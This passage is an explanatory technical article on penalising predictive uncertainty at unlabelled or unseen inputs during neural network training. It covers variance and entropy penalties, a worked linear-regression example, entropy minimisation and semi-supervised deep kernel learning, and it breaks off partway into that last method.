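# Uncertainty regularisation on unseen inputs in neural network training

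## Predictive uncertainty and where a penalty is applied

A neural network learns a task from labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the name of the object shown, or patient records paired with what later happened to the patient. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the labels. Practitioners usually add a regulariser, a penalty term that favours some solutions over others without reference to any single label. The most familiar regulariser, weight decay, penalises large parameters.

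Uncertainty regularisation on unseen inputs instead applies a penalty that depends on how confident the network's predictions are at inputs whose labels are not used in training. These inputs can be unlabelled records, held-out examples, synthetic points, or the cases later used to evaluate the network. Because no label can correct the network at these inputs, the penalty has to be based on a view of how uncertain a good model should be there, and researchers hold opposite views on that.

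### The predictive distribution

A network that forecasts tomorrow's temperature may return the single number 18. A predictive distribution is a fuller answer, which assigns a probability to every possible label at the given input. For the temperature it might be a bell curve centred on 18 degrees; for a classifier it is a list of class probabilities that sum to one. Bayesian statistics obtains this distribution by averaging. One starts from a prior distribution over the parameters θ, updates it on the labelled data D to get a posterior distribution, and then averages the predictions of all parameter settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

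$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The chapter *Regression* in Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes (2006) contrasts this with the usual non-Bayesian practice of choosing one parameter setting and predicting from that alone.

The two factors inside the integral correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the noise or ambiguity in the labels, which remains even for someone who knows the right θ. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and knowledge, and appears as a posterior spread over many values of θ. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a person who speaks no Swahili. This person may put even odds on a coin landing heads, and also on the Swahili word "kichwa" meaning "head" rather than "tail". A dictionary would remove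 the epistemic uncertainty about the word, but not the aleatoric uncertainty about the coin.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one sets up the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with the same coin, since an observer who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Similarly, in machine learning, measuring an additional feature of each case can reduce aleatoric uncertainty that no number of further examples with the original features would remove, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more critical of the distinction. They find that the literature uses each term for several different mathematical quantities, and argue that two concepts are too few for what researchers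 want to do with them.

The distinction still matters here because more labelled data can shrink epistemic uncertainty. A penalty at an unseen input adds no label, so any change it makes to the reported uncertainty depends on an assumption about how unseen inputs relate to the labelled ones.

### Four ways of obtaining a variance

Variance is the usual summary of uncertainty for numerical predictions. Predictive variance measures how much a model's predictions at one input vary across the parameter settings that are plausible given the data, or across some substitute for those settings.

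A Gaussian process gives this variance in closed form. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together, and for common kernels the link weakens with distance. After conditioning on n labelled examples, the variance at a new input x∗ is

$$\mathbb{V}[f(x_*)] = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^{\top}\,(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,k_*$$

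where K holds the kernel values among the labelled inputs, k∗ those between x∗ and the labelled inputs, and σₙ² is the noise variance. The first term is the variance before any data arrive, and the second is the part that the data remove. With one noise-free example and the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs, the variance at distance d from the example works out as 1 − exp(−d²). That is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The observed labels appear nowhere in the formula, a property that *Regression* points out. Once the kernel is fixed, only the positions of the inputs matter, and a penalty on this variance has something to act on only if training can change the kernel.

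Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training, and was originally used to reduce overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with dropout can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference, and that leaving dropout on at prediction time gives an uncertainty estimate. The network processes the same input T times, with a new random selection of units switched off each time. The predictive variance is the sample variance of the T outputs plus a constant for the noise. The method does not change the network, so it works on models already trained with dropout.

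An ensemble replaces the random selections with separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train M networks from different random starting points on differently shuffled data, and recommend five as a default. Each network returns a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². With μ∗ for the average of the means, the variance of the ensemble is

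$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2 + \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mu_m^2 - \mu_*^2\Big)$$

The first term averages the networks' noise estimates, and the bracket measures how much their forecasts differ. If five networks forecast 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 degrees, each with a noise variance of 1, the bracket equals 2 and the total variance is 3.

The noise estimates σₘ² come from a variance output: the last layer of the network returns two numbers, μ(x) and σ²(x), and training minimises

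$$\frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,\sigma^2(x)}$$

A large σ² shrinks the second term but raises the first, and for a given error the sum is smallest when σ² equals the squared error. The network therefore learns where its errors tend to be large without any labels for the uncertainty, as Kendall and Gal (2017) emphasise in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. It learns to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, which they warn does not alone identify inputs unlike the training data. The loss also does not apply at an unlabelled input, where there is no y, so the variance output there is extrapolated unless a penalty acts on it. Authors often add the noise estimate to the spread between predictions and call the sum "predictive variance", so it is worth checking which part a given penalty affects.

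### Entropy, calibration and shift

Classifiers call for a different summary. The entropy of a list of class probabilities,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes. With two classes and natural logarithms, an even split gives the maximum of 0.69, a 90–10 split gives 0.33 and a 99–1 split gives 0.06. Low entropy means a confident prediction. It does not follow that the model has good grounds for confidence: Gal and Ghahramani sketch a case in which a single fitted function, extended far beyond its training data, assigns a class probability 1 while many other plausible functions would have disagreed.

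Entropy also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. If two ensemble members both predict 50–50, their averaged prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. The result is the same if one predicts 100–0 and the other 0–100. All of the entropy comes from uncertainty within the members in the first case and from disagreement between them in the second. A common convention treats the average entropy of the members as the aleatoric part and the remainder as the epistemic part. Bickford Smith and colleagues caution that with finite data these are only estimates of the irreducible and reducible uncertainty, and can be poor ones.

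A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Dong's (2023) review of uncertainty measures, *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks*, describes the usual measure, expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting test predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. For numerical predictions, calibration requires the stated variances to match the size of the squared errors. Calibration is separate from accuracy, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress. If two classes are equally common, a model that always gives each a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish them. Measuring calibration also requires labels, and unseen inputs by definition contribute none to training.

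Much of the interest in unseen inputs comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. In *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Chan, Alaa and colleagues (2020) give the example of predicting prostate cancer mortality in a country where privacy rules make the outcomes unavailable, using a model trained on patients elsewhere. The two populations may differ in make-up, but a patient with given characteristics faces the same risk in both. Under semantic shift, the model receives inputs that belong to none of the classes it was trained on, as when a classifier of handwritten digits receives a letter.

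How confident a model should be depends on the kind of shift. One of the known labels is still correct for the foreign patient, so a confident prediction may be appropriate. The letter belongs to none of the available classes, and a digit classifier can do little better than spread its probability evenly. A penalty that suits one kind of shift can therefore be wrong for the other, and a pool of unlabelled data may contain both.

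### The general objective

Most of the methods in this field fit one template. Let (xᵢ, yᵢ) be the n labelled examples, and let x̃ⱼ be the m penalised inputs, meaning the inputs at which the method computes its penalty. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, f(x) is the whole prediction at x, including any variance, and R is the penalty. The penalty strength λ, which some papers write as α, weights the second term. Setting λ = 0 removes that term and leaves ordinary supervised training.

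R contains no label, so a penalty on entropy does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. For example, a two-class prediction of 70–30 has an entropy of 0.61 whether the favoured class is right or wrong. The two sums also share parameters θ, so a penalty at one set of inputs can change predictions at all other inputs, including the labelled examples.

Three choices define a method within this template: the inputs, the quantity and the direction. The inputs may come from the same population as the labelled data, a shifted population, a collection of outliers or a generator of synthetic points. The quantity may be a variance, an entropy or the magnitude of the output. Bickford Smith and colleagues measure uncertainty as the lowest expected loss achievable given one's beliefs, so the choice between variance and entropy depends on the loss. Squared error gives the variance, and the logarithmic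 loss that classifiers usually minimise gives the entropy. Magnitude can be related to uncertainty, although it is not itself a measure of it. For example, a classifier converts its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and if all the scores shrink to zero, the probabilities become equal.

Setting the penalty R to the variance lowers the variance, setting R to minus the variance raises it, and setting R to the squared distance between the output and a constant c holds the output near c. Two methods can differ only in this choice. Jean, Xie and Ermon (2018), in *Semi-supervised Deep Kernel Learning*, minimise a loss that includes the average predictive variance at unlabelled inputs. Chan and colleagues' method, transductive dropout, trains the variance to be high at unlabelled inputs and low at labelled ones. Both papers justify their variance terms as posterior regularisation,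 which adds a requirement on the posterior distribution beyond what the prior and the labelled data imply. That framework allows either sign, so the choice of sign has to be justified by beliefs about the data.

The penalised inputs can also serve two different purposes. In the inductive setting, unlabelled inputs help train a model that will make predictions on other inputs. In the transductive setting, the penalised inputs are exactly the ones whose labels the user wants. A hospital works inductively if it uses this year's unlabelled records to build a model for next year's patients. It works transductively if it only wants predictions for the records it already has, and the penalty has then directly shaped the uncertainty estimates a doctor will read. Jean and colleagues developed their theory for both settings and tested it in the inductive one, while Chan and colleagues describe their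 method as closer to the transductive setting.

A training method can treat uncertainty on unseen inputs in four ways. It can lower the uncertainty, assuming the inputs resemble the labelled data closely enough for a good model to be confident about them. It can raise the uncertainty, on the ground that the labelled data represent inputs from a shifted population badly. It can hold the outputs near a cautious value, as outlier exposure does when it trains a classifier to give near-uniform class probabilities on an auxiliary set of outliers. Or it can leave unseen inputs out of training, since, as Chan and colleagues concede, exact Bayesian inference with an appropriate prior would get the uncertainty under covariate shift right from the labelled data alone.

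## How penalising unseen inputs differs from penalising training inputs

Most common regularisers act on a network's parameters or on its predictions at the training inputs. Each training input has a label, and the loss on that label limits how far a penalty can move the prediction. An unseen input has no such loss, so a penalty there is limited only because moving the prediction changes parameters that also affect the labelled examples. This difference can be stated exactly for linear regression, but it is easier to start with the familiar penalties on training inputs.

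### Penalties that compete with a label

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, and does not depend on any inputs. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, observe that most other regularisers also act on weights or hidden units, and they test two that act on the output probabilities instead. One of these, the confidence penalty, rewards entropy. On each training example it changes the loss to

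$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x) - \lambda\, H\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

With two classes and λ = 1, the first term is smallest when the correct class has probability 1, and the second is smallest when it has probability 0.5. Their sum is smallest at about 0.78, so the network still favours the correct class, but less strongly. An input without a label has only the second term, so its loss is smallest when both classes have probability 0.5, whatever the true class.

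The other method, label smoothing, mixes each label with a uniform distribution over the classes. With two classes and a 10% weight on the uniform distribution, the target for the correct class is 0.95, and predicting 0.95 minimises the loss. Pereyra and colleagues show that both methods penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prediction p and the uniform distribution u. KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. The confidence penalty uses KL(p‖u), which for K classes equals log K − H(p) and so never exceeds log K. Label smoothing uses KL(u‖p), which grows without limit as the predicted probability of any class approaches zero. Without the label, only KL(u‖p) remains, and outlier exposure minimises this term on a set of outliers.

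Applying label smoothing or the confidence penalty to training inputs brought modest gains. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network with dropout had an error rate of 7.04%, which fell to 6.89% with label smoothing and 6.77% with the confidence penalty. On a speech recognition benchmark, the error rate for speech sounds fell from 23.2% to 21.6% with label smoothing and 22.0% with the confidence penalty. Neither method made a clear difference to machine translation once the network also used dropout, and the confidence penalty did not help on CIFAR-10 when the training set included altered copies of the images.

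A penalty can also act on a variance output. Schneuing, Igashov and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Distribution Learning for De Novo Drug Design*, do this in DrugFlow, a model that generates candidate drug molecules. DrugFlow predicts how each atom should move at each step of the generation, together with a variance σ² for the error of that prediction. To the usual loss for a variance output they add

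$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\sigma^2-1)^2$$

with λ = 10, because they found that it stabilised training. This penalty pulls the variance towards 1 and not towards 0. It is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on σ² with mean 1 and variance 1/λ.

When the penalty is applied at training inputs, the labels still influence the predicted variance. For a single output with a squared error of 4, the loss is smallest at σ² = 4 without the penalty and at about 1.12 with it. For a squared error of 0.25, the minimum moves from 0.25 to 0.96. The larger error still gets the larger variance, but the range is much narrower. This is consistent with DrugFlow's uncertainty scores, most of which lie between 0.85 and 0.92. Schneuing and colleagues report that higher scores still mark unusual bond lengths and atoms that collide with the protein. At unlabelled inputs, the penalty would act alone and push σ² towards 1 everywhere,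 so the variance would no longer rank inputs by their error.

### The derivation for linear regression

Let the model be f(x) = wᵀx, with squared error as the loss, and let the penalty be the average squared output at the penalised inputs:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_U\big[(w^{\top}x)^2\big]$$

This penalises the size of the outputs, as some reinforcement learning methods do, rather than their variance. It still lowers the variance, which makes it a convenient test case.

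The penalty can be written as λwᵀΣ_U w, where Σ_U = E_U[xxᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of the penalised inputs. If the inputs have mean zero, the diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each input variable. With Σ_L = XᵀX/n for the training inputs, setting the gradient of L to zero gives

$$w = (\Sigma_L + \lambda\Sigma_U)^{-1}\,\frac{X^{\top}y}{n}$$

If the penalised inputs are the training inputs, Σ_U equals Σ_L, and the solution is the ordinary least-squares estimate with every coefficient divided by 1 + λ.

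For other penalised inputs the factors differ. Suppose both matrices are diagonal, with entries sᵢ for the training inputs and uᵢ for the penalised ones. The penalty then multiplies each least-squares coefficient by

$$a_i = \frac{s_i}{s_i + \lambda u_i}$$

The penalty shrinks a coefficient most when the unseen inputs vary a lot in its direction and the training inputs vary little. Moving coefficient i a distance Δ from its least-squares value raises the training loss by sᵢΔ², so a larger sᵢ limits the shrinkage. If the training inputs do not vary at all in some direction, sᵢ is zero, and even a very weak penalty sets that coefficient to zero.

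Weight decay also fits this formula. In linear regression, the sum of squared coefficients equals the average squared output over inputs whose second-moment matrix is the identity. Weight decay (ridge regression) therefore penalises outputs on imaginary inputs that vary equally in every direction. Weight decay, too, shrinks the coefficients more along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary.

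### A worked example

Take two input variables. Among the training inputs their second moments are 1 and 0.01, and among the unseen inputs they are 1 and 4, so the second variable barely varies in training but varies widely afterwards. There are 100 training examples, the label noise has variance σ² = 1, λ is 0.1 and the true first coefficient is 1. The expected squared error on the unseen inputs, leaving out the noise in their own labels, is

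$$\sum_i u_i\left[a_i^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n s_i} + (1-a_i)^2\,w_i^2\right]$$

The first term in the bracket is the predictive variance, here the spread of the predictions over repeated draws of the training labels. The second is the squared bias, the systematic error from shrinking the true coefficients wᵢ.

Without a penalty, both factors aᵢ are 1. A penalty on the training inputs reduces both to 0.91. A penalty on the unseen inputs also reduces the first to 0.91, but reduces the second to 0.01/0.41, or 0.024. The table gives the results for three values of the true second coefficient, w₂.

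| Penalty, with λ = 0.1 | Predictive variance | Error if w₂ = 0 | Error if w₂ = 1 | Error if w₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| Outputs at training inputs | 3.31 | 3.32 | 3.36 | 3.45 |
| Weight decay | 0.04 | 0.05 | 3.36 | 13.27 |
| Outputs at unseen inputs | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.83 | 15.25 |

The penalty on unseen inputs reduces the variance from 4.01 to 0.01 whatever the value of w₂. The error also falls if w₂ is 0, but it almost quadruples if w₂ is 2. The variance term does not contain the true coefficients, so the variance alone cannot show whether the error has fallen or risen. In this example, the penalty gives a lower error than no penalty when w₂ is between about −1.02 and 1.02, and a lower error than the penalty at the training inputs when w₂ is between about −0.94 and 0.94.

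The problem is also hard to detect from the training loss. When w₂ is 2, the penalty shrinks the second coefficient to about 0.05 on average. This lowers the penalty term by 1.6 but raises the mean squared training error by only 0.04, which is too little to notice with 100 examples and a noise variance of 1. Weight decay does nearly as badly here, because the same problem arises whenever a penalty controls a coefficient that the labels barely determine. Penalising unseen inputs puts the most pressure on the coefficients that matter most for those inputs.

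A Bayesian interpretation leads to the same conclusion. Penalising the unseen inputs is equivalent to placing a Gaussian prior on w with mean zero and covariance σ²Σ_U⁻¹/(nλ). For w₂ this prior has a standard deviation of 0.16, so a true value of 2 is more than twelve standard deviations from the mean. Penalising the training inputs instead gives a standard deviation of 3.2, which puts 2 within one standard deviation. With the unseen-input prior, the average posterior variance on the unseen inputs is 0.11, again regardless of w₂. The posterior is therefore somewhat underconfident if w₂ is 0, when the expected squared error is 0.02, and badly overconfident if w₂ is 2, when the error is 15.25.

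### When zero is a good guess

Whether the penalty helps therefore depends on whether the true responses at the unseen inputs are small. *On Semi-Supervised Linear Regression in Covariate Shift Problems* (Ryan and Culp, 2015) builds on this idea with a method that fits the labelled examples while shrinking the predictions on the unlabelled inputs towards zero. Because the labels are centred, zero is the average response in the labelled data. One motivating application is drug discovery, where the labelled compounds are drugs with known effects and the unlabelled ones are new candidates that may be very different.

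They illustrate the idea with two variables that are always equal in the labelled data and always opposite in the unlabelled data. The labels determine only the sum of the two coefficients, while the unlabelled predictions depend only on their difference, which the penalty sets to zero. The penalised model therefore predicts zero at every unlabelled input. This is exactly right if the true coefficients are equal, but far from the true responses if the coefficients are opposite and large.

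Ryan and Culp call the favourable coefficient vectors "lucky" and the others "unlucky". In the example above, w₂ = 0 is lucky and w₂ = 2 is unlucky. They conjecture that lucky cases are more common in problems with many variables of which only a few matter, because the true coefficients are then more likely to point away from the directions in which the unlabelled data lie. They also note that ridge regression and similar supervised methods would predict close to zero in the unlucky two-variable case. This is a fair defence of their method against those alternatives, but it does not make the predictions more reliable.

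In a second two-variable example, they compare the methods' errors on the unlabelled inputs, setting each method's penalty to its best strength. Their method never does worse than the supervised fit, as expected, because a very weak penalty leaves that fit almost unchanged. But finding the best strength requires labels for the unlabelled inputs, or a substitute such as the predicted labels that *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wang, 2023) uses to choose among ridge models. *A generalized linear joint trained framework for semi-supervised learning of sparse features* (2020) extends this kind of penalty from linear to logistic regression.

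Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, start from the same data, with labelled inputs from one population and unlabelled inputs from another, and arrive at nearly the opposite rule. They look for the linear estimator with the smallest worst-case error on the unlabelled population, over all true coefficient vectors up to a given length. When both second-moment matrices are diagonal, this estimator multiplies each least-squares coefficient by

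$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{c}{\sqrt{u_i}}\right)$$

where the constant c depends on the permitted length. It shrinks least in the directions that vary most among the unseen inputs, because mistakes in those directions cost most.

In the worked example, suppose the true coefficient vector has length at most √2, which allows both coefficients to be 1. The minimax rule keeps about 67% of the second coefficient and 33% of the first, and its expected error is at most 2.67. The output penalty on unseen inputs with λ = 0.1 keeps 2% of the second coefficient, and its expected error can reach 7.63, compared with 4.01 for the fit without a penalty.

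Lei and colleagues also consider the average error instead of the worst case. If the true coefficients come from a Gaussian prior centred on zero with the same variance r² in every direction, the best linear estimator is plain ridge regression with λ = σ²/(nr²), wherever the unseen inputs lie. In the example, r = 1 gives λ = 0.01 and an average error of 2.01. An output penalty on the unseen inputs also reaches 2.01 if λ is reduced from 0.1 to 0.0025, so much of its excess error in the table comes from setting λ too high. But under this prior it cannot do better than ridge regression. Knowing where the unseen inputs lie justifies changing the estimate only if one also believes that the responses there are likely to be small.

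### A dropout penalty computed on unlabelled text

Unlabelled inputs from the same population as the training data have a less contentious use than the inputs from a different population discussed so far. They can be used to estimate more accurately a penalty that training would apply anyway. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) shows how this works for dropout in generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression.

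For such a model, with coefficients w, the part of the loss that depends on w is −y(wᵀx) + A(wᵀx), where A is a convex function that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dropout here sets each input feature to zero with probability δ and scales up the surviving features so that their averages stay the same. Averaging over this noise leaves the term with the label y unchanged, since it is linear in x. Only the second term changes. Dropout training therefore amounts to ordinary training plus the penalty

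$$R(w) = \sum_i \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[A(w^{\top}\tilde{x}_i)\big] - A(w^{\top}x_i)\Big)$$

where x̃ᵢ is the noisy copy of xᵢ. No label appears in it. For logistic regression, with pᵢ for the predicted probability of the positive class, the penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2$$

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for a 50–50 prediction, 0.09 for 90–10 and 0.01 for 99–1. The penalty therefore favours confident predictions as well as small coefficients, whereas the confidence penalty discourages confident predictions. Consistent with this, Pereyra and colleagues found that a network trained with dropout on handwritten digits gave probabilities close to 0 or 1.

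Because of the factor x²ᵢⱼ, a coefficient adds nothing to the penalty in examples where its feature is zero. A rare word can therefore keep a large coefficient if the model makes confident predictions for the documents containing it. In a simulation with 50 rare but informative features and 1,000 uninformative ones, dropout correctly classified 73% of the cases with an active informative feature, compared with 66% for weight decay.

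Since R needs no labels, Wager and colleagues also compute it on unlabelled documents. They multiply the unlabelled part by a discount factor chosen by cross-validation, and find that values from 0.1 to 0.4 work well. They then rescale the sum so that adding documents does not by itself strengthen the penalty. As in entropy minimisation, the aim is to make confident predictions on unlabelled as well as labelled data.

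In linear regression, the dropout penalty is nearly the same as the output penalty derived above. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) becomes a constant, and applying dropout only to the unseen inputs gives λwᵀΣ_U w, with λ = δ/(1 − δ) and the off-diagonal entries of Σ_U removed. Σ_U is already diagonal in the worked example, so a dropout rate of δ = 1/11 would give the same penalty as λ = 0.1, and the same error of 15.25 when w₂ is 2.

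Their experiments did not test such a shift. They split each of six text collections into equal parts for training, unlabelled data and testing. Using the unlabelled part raised accuracy on five of the six, by between 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points, and lowered it on a small set of film reviews from 81.2% to 80.3%. In a larger test with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled film reviews, accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.5% with single words as features. The unlabelled reviews included neutral ones, while the labelled and test reviews were all positive or negative, so the method tolerated at least a mild mismatch. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether the added confidence was justified.

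Unlabelled inputs can also improve a linear model without any penalty on its outputs. In one setting of *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (2026), a large unlabelled sample is used only to estimate the second-moment matrix of the inputs. The loss combines this matrix with the labelled examples but does not pull predictions at the unlabelled inputs towards zero. Yuval and Rosset show a limit to what unlabelled data can add in linear models. They prove that with Gaussian inputs, their semi-supervised method can improve on the supervised fit or on a model that ignores the inputs, but not on both at once.

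### Learned features

In linear regression, the entries sᵢ determine how strongly the labels counteract a penalty, and the data fix these entries. A neural network also learns its features, so a penalty on unseen inputs can change which inputs count as similar to the labelled ones. Jean and colleagues' variance penalty relies on this. Their model feeds a network's learned features into a Gaussian process, so training can lower the variance by moving the features of unlabelled inputs closer to those of labelled ones.

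The loss on the labelled data counteracts such a change in the features only if the new features fit the labels worse. When several sets of features fit the labels equally well, the penalty selects the set with the lowest variance at the unseen inputs. This choice is sound if inputs that the features place close together have similar labels, but the labelled data cannot show whether they do.

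## The case for lowering uncertainty on unseen inputs

Researchers who lower uncertainty on unseen inputs assume that inputs form groups whose members usually share a label. Photographs of cats, for example, look more like each other than like photographs of lorries. If this assumption is true, a few labels per group are enough to label the rest, and a good model should be confident at most unlabelled inputs. A model that gives two classes equal probability in the middle of a dense group has probably put the boundary between them in the wrong place.

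This view is known as the cluster assumption. In its usual form, it holds that the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, should pass through regions with few inputs.

Learning from unlabelled inputs requires some assumption of this kind. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) point out that an unlabelled example adds nothing to a classifier's likelihood, because its label could be any of the classes and their predicted probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are. According to *Relatively Smart* (2026), later work in learning theory also shows that unlabelled data do not improve worst-case error rates without assumptions about the distribution, although they can help greatly for particular input distributions.

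The cluster assumption also doesn't cover inputs outside the clusters. *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance* (2026) cites a 2007 proof by Rigollet that unlabelled data cannot reduce the error there. A penalty computed on every unlabelled input still raises confidence on these inputs, even though the assumption doesn't justify it. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) warns that where the assumption is false, unlabelled data can make a classifier worse than one trained on labelled data alone.

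### Entropy minimisation

Grandvalet and Bengio turned the cluster assumption into a training objective. Earlier statistical work had shown that unlabelled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap, so anyone who expects to benefit from them should expect little overlap. Entropy measures the overlap. They express this expectation as a prior that makes parameters more probable when the average entropy of the predictions is low. The most probable parameters then minimise

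$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}H\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x}_j)\big)$$

The first sum is the usual loss on the labelled examples, and the second is the entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled ones. With λ = 1, this objective includes a version of self-training, in which a classifier repeatedly adopts its own confident predictions as labels. Grandvalet and Bengio prefer to adjust λ so that the unlabelled data count for less when they do not help.

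With two classes, let z be the classifier's score, so that the first class has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of the entropy with respect to z is −z p(1 − p), so a training step that lowers the entropy moves the score further from zero. A 70–30 prediction moves towards 100–0 whichever class is correct. This effect is strongest at about 82–18 and vanishes at 50–50 and at certainty. The labelled examples therefore have to put an unlabelled input on the correct side of the boundary before the entropy penalty can help.

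Training can also reduce the entropy without moving the boundary into a gap between clusters, most simply by scaling up all the scores. Doubling them turns a 70–30 prediction into about 84–16 and leaves the boundary where it was. Grandvalet and Bengio limit this with weight decay, which penalises the large weights needed for confidence close to the boundary and so favours a boundary with few inputs near it.

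A flexible function can also change abruptly between data points, so its boundary can cut through a cluster even when its predictions are confident at every point. This is a particular problem for neural networks. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) addresses this by adding a second penalty on the largest change in the prediction within a small distance of each input.

A third way, known as collapse, is to assign every unlabelled input to the same class, which brings the entropy to zero. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, describe a milder form, "easy-class bias", in which the classifier assigns too many inputs to the classes it finds easiest. A common remedy is to reward the entropy of the average prediction while penalising the entropy of each individual one. A two-class model that predicts 100–0 for every input has an average prediction with zero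 entropy, whereas one that predicts 100–0 for half the inputs and 0–100 for the rest has an average of 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. This remedy can do harm when the true classes are unequal in size, so Ma and colleagues estimate the class proportions during training instead of assuming they are equal.

They also object that the loss pushes a prediction less strongly as the prediction nears certainty, so the most confident examples contribute least to training. Their revised loss rescales the push to prevent this. This makes sense if the most confident predictions are also the most reliable, but it also gives confident mistakes more influence.

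Grandvalet and Bengio tested the entropy penalty under both favourable and unfavourable conditions. In the favourable experiments, each of two classes formed a single Gaussian cluster in 50 dimensions. Grandvalet and Bengio varied the overlap between the classes, the number of labels (50 to 200) and the number of unlabelled examples (up to 100 times as many). Averaged over all 75 combinations, logistic regression had an error rate of 14.9% using the labels alone and 14.1% with the entropy penalty. With every example labelled it would have reached 10.4%, so the penalty closed a little under a fifth of the gap. Most of the benefit came when the classes overlapped little, as the theory predicts.

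For the unfavourable case, they kept the two clusters but changed the labels so that the true boundary cut each cluster through the middle. Cross-validation, which compares settings on labelled examples left out of training, then selected values of λ close to zero, and the error was nearly the same as without unlabelled data. A mixture model, which fits a Gaussian to each class, did steadily worse as the amount of unlabelled data increased. The entropy penalty was safe in this test because cross-validation on the labelled data could detect the problem and nearly remove the penalty. This protection depends on the labelled examples being representative of the unlabelled ones.

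The gain on real data was small. With about 37 labelled photographs, the error rate for recognising seven facial expressions fell from 53.6% to 52.0%, a difference about the size of the reported margins of error.

### Semi-supervised deep kernel learning

Regression has no classes or decision boundary, so the cluster assumption does not carry over directly. Jean and colleagues instead assume that good features should place unlabelled inputs near labelled ones. Their method, semi-supervised deep kernel learning (SSDKL), adds a variance penalty to deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process.

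In deep kernel learning, a network with weights w turns each input x into a short list of features h(x), and the kernel compares the features instead of the raw inputs:

$$k(x,x') = \phi_f^2\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2}{2\phi_l^2}\right)$$

The signal variance φ_f² sets the overall scale of the function, and the length scale φ_l sets how quickly the link between two inputs weakens with the distance between their features. Training chooses these two numbers, the noise variance and the weights w together. It does so by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels averaged over all the functions that the Gaussian process allows. In the form that Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, give, and leaving out a constant, this means minimising

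$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert K+\sigma_n^2 I\rvert \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,y^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y$$

The first term penalises complexity and falls as the features of the labelled examples become more similar. The second measures the fit to the labels.

Two labelled examples show how the terms interact. Suppose both kernel parameters are 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the network moves the two examples from far apart to the same point. If both labels are 1, the total falls from 1.0 to −1.5, so training favours the move. If the labels are 1 and −1, the total rises from 1.0 to 98, because no function can take both values at one point. The loss on labelled data therefore strongly penalises features that merge examples with different labels.

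SSDKL adds the predictive variance at the m unlabelled inputs:

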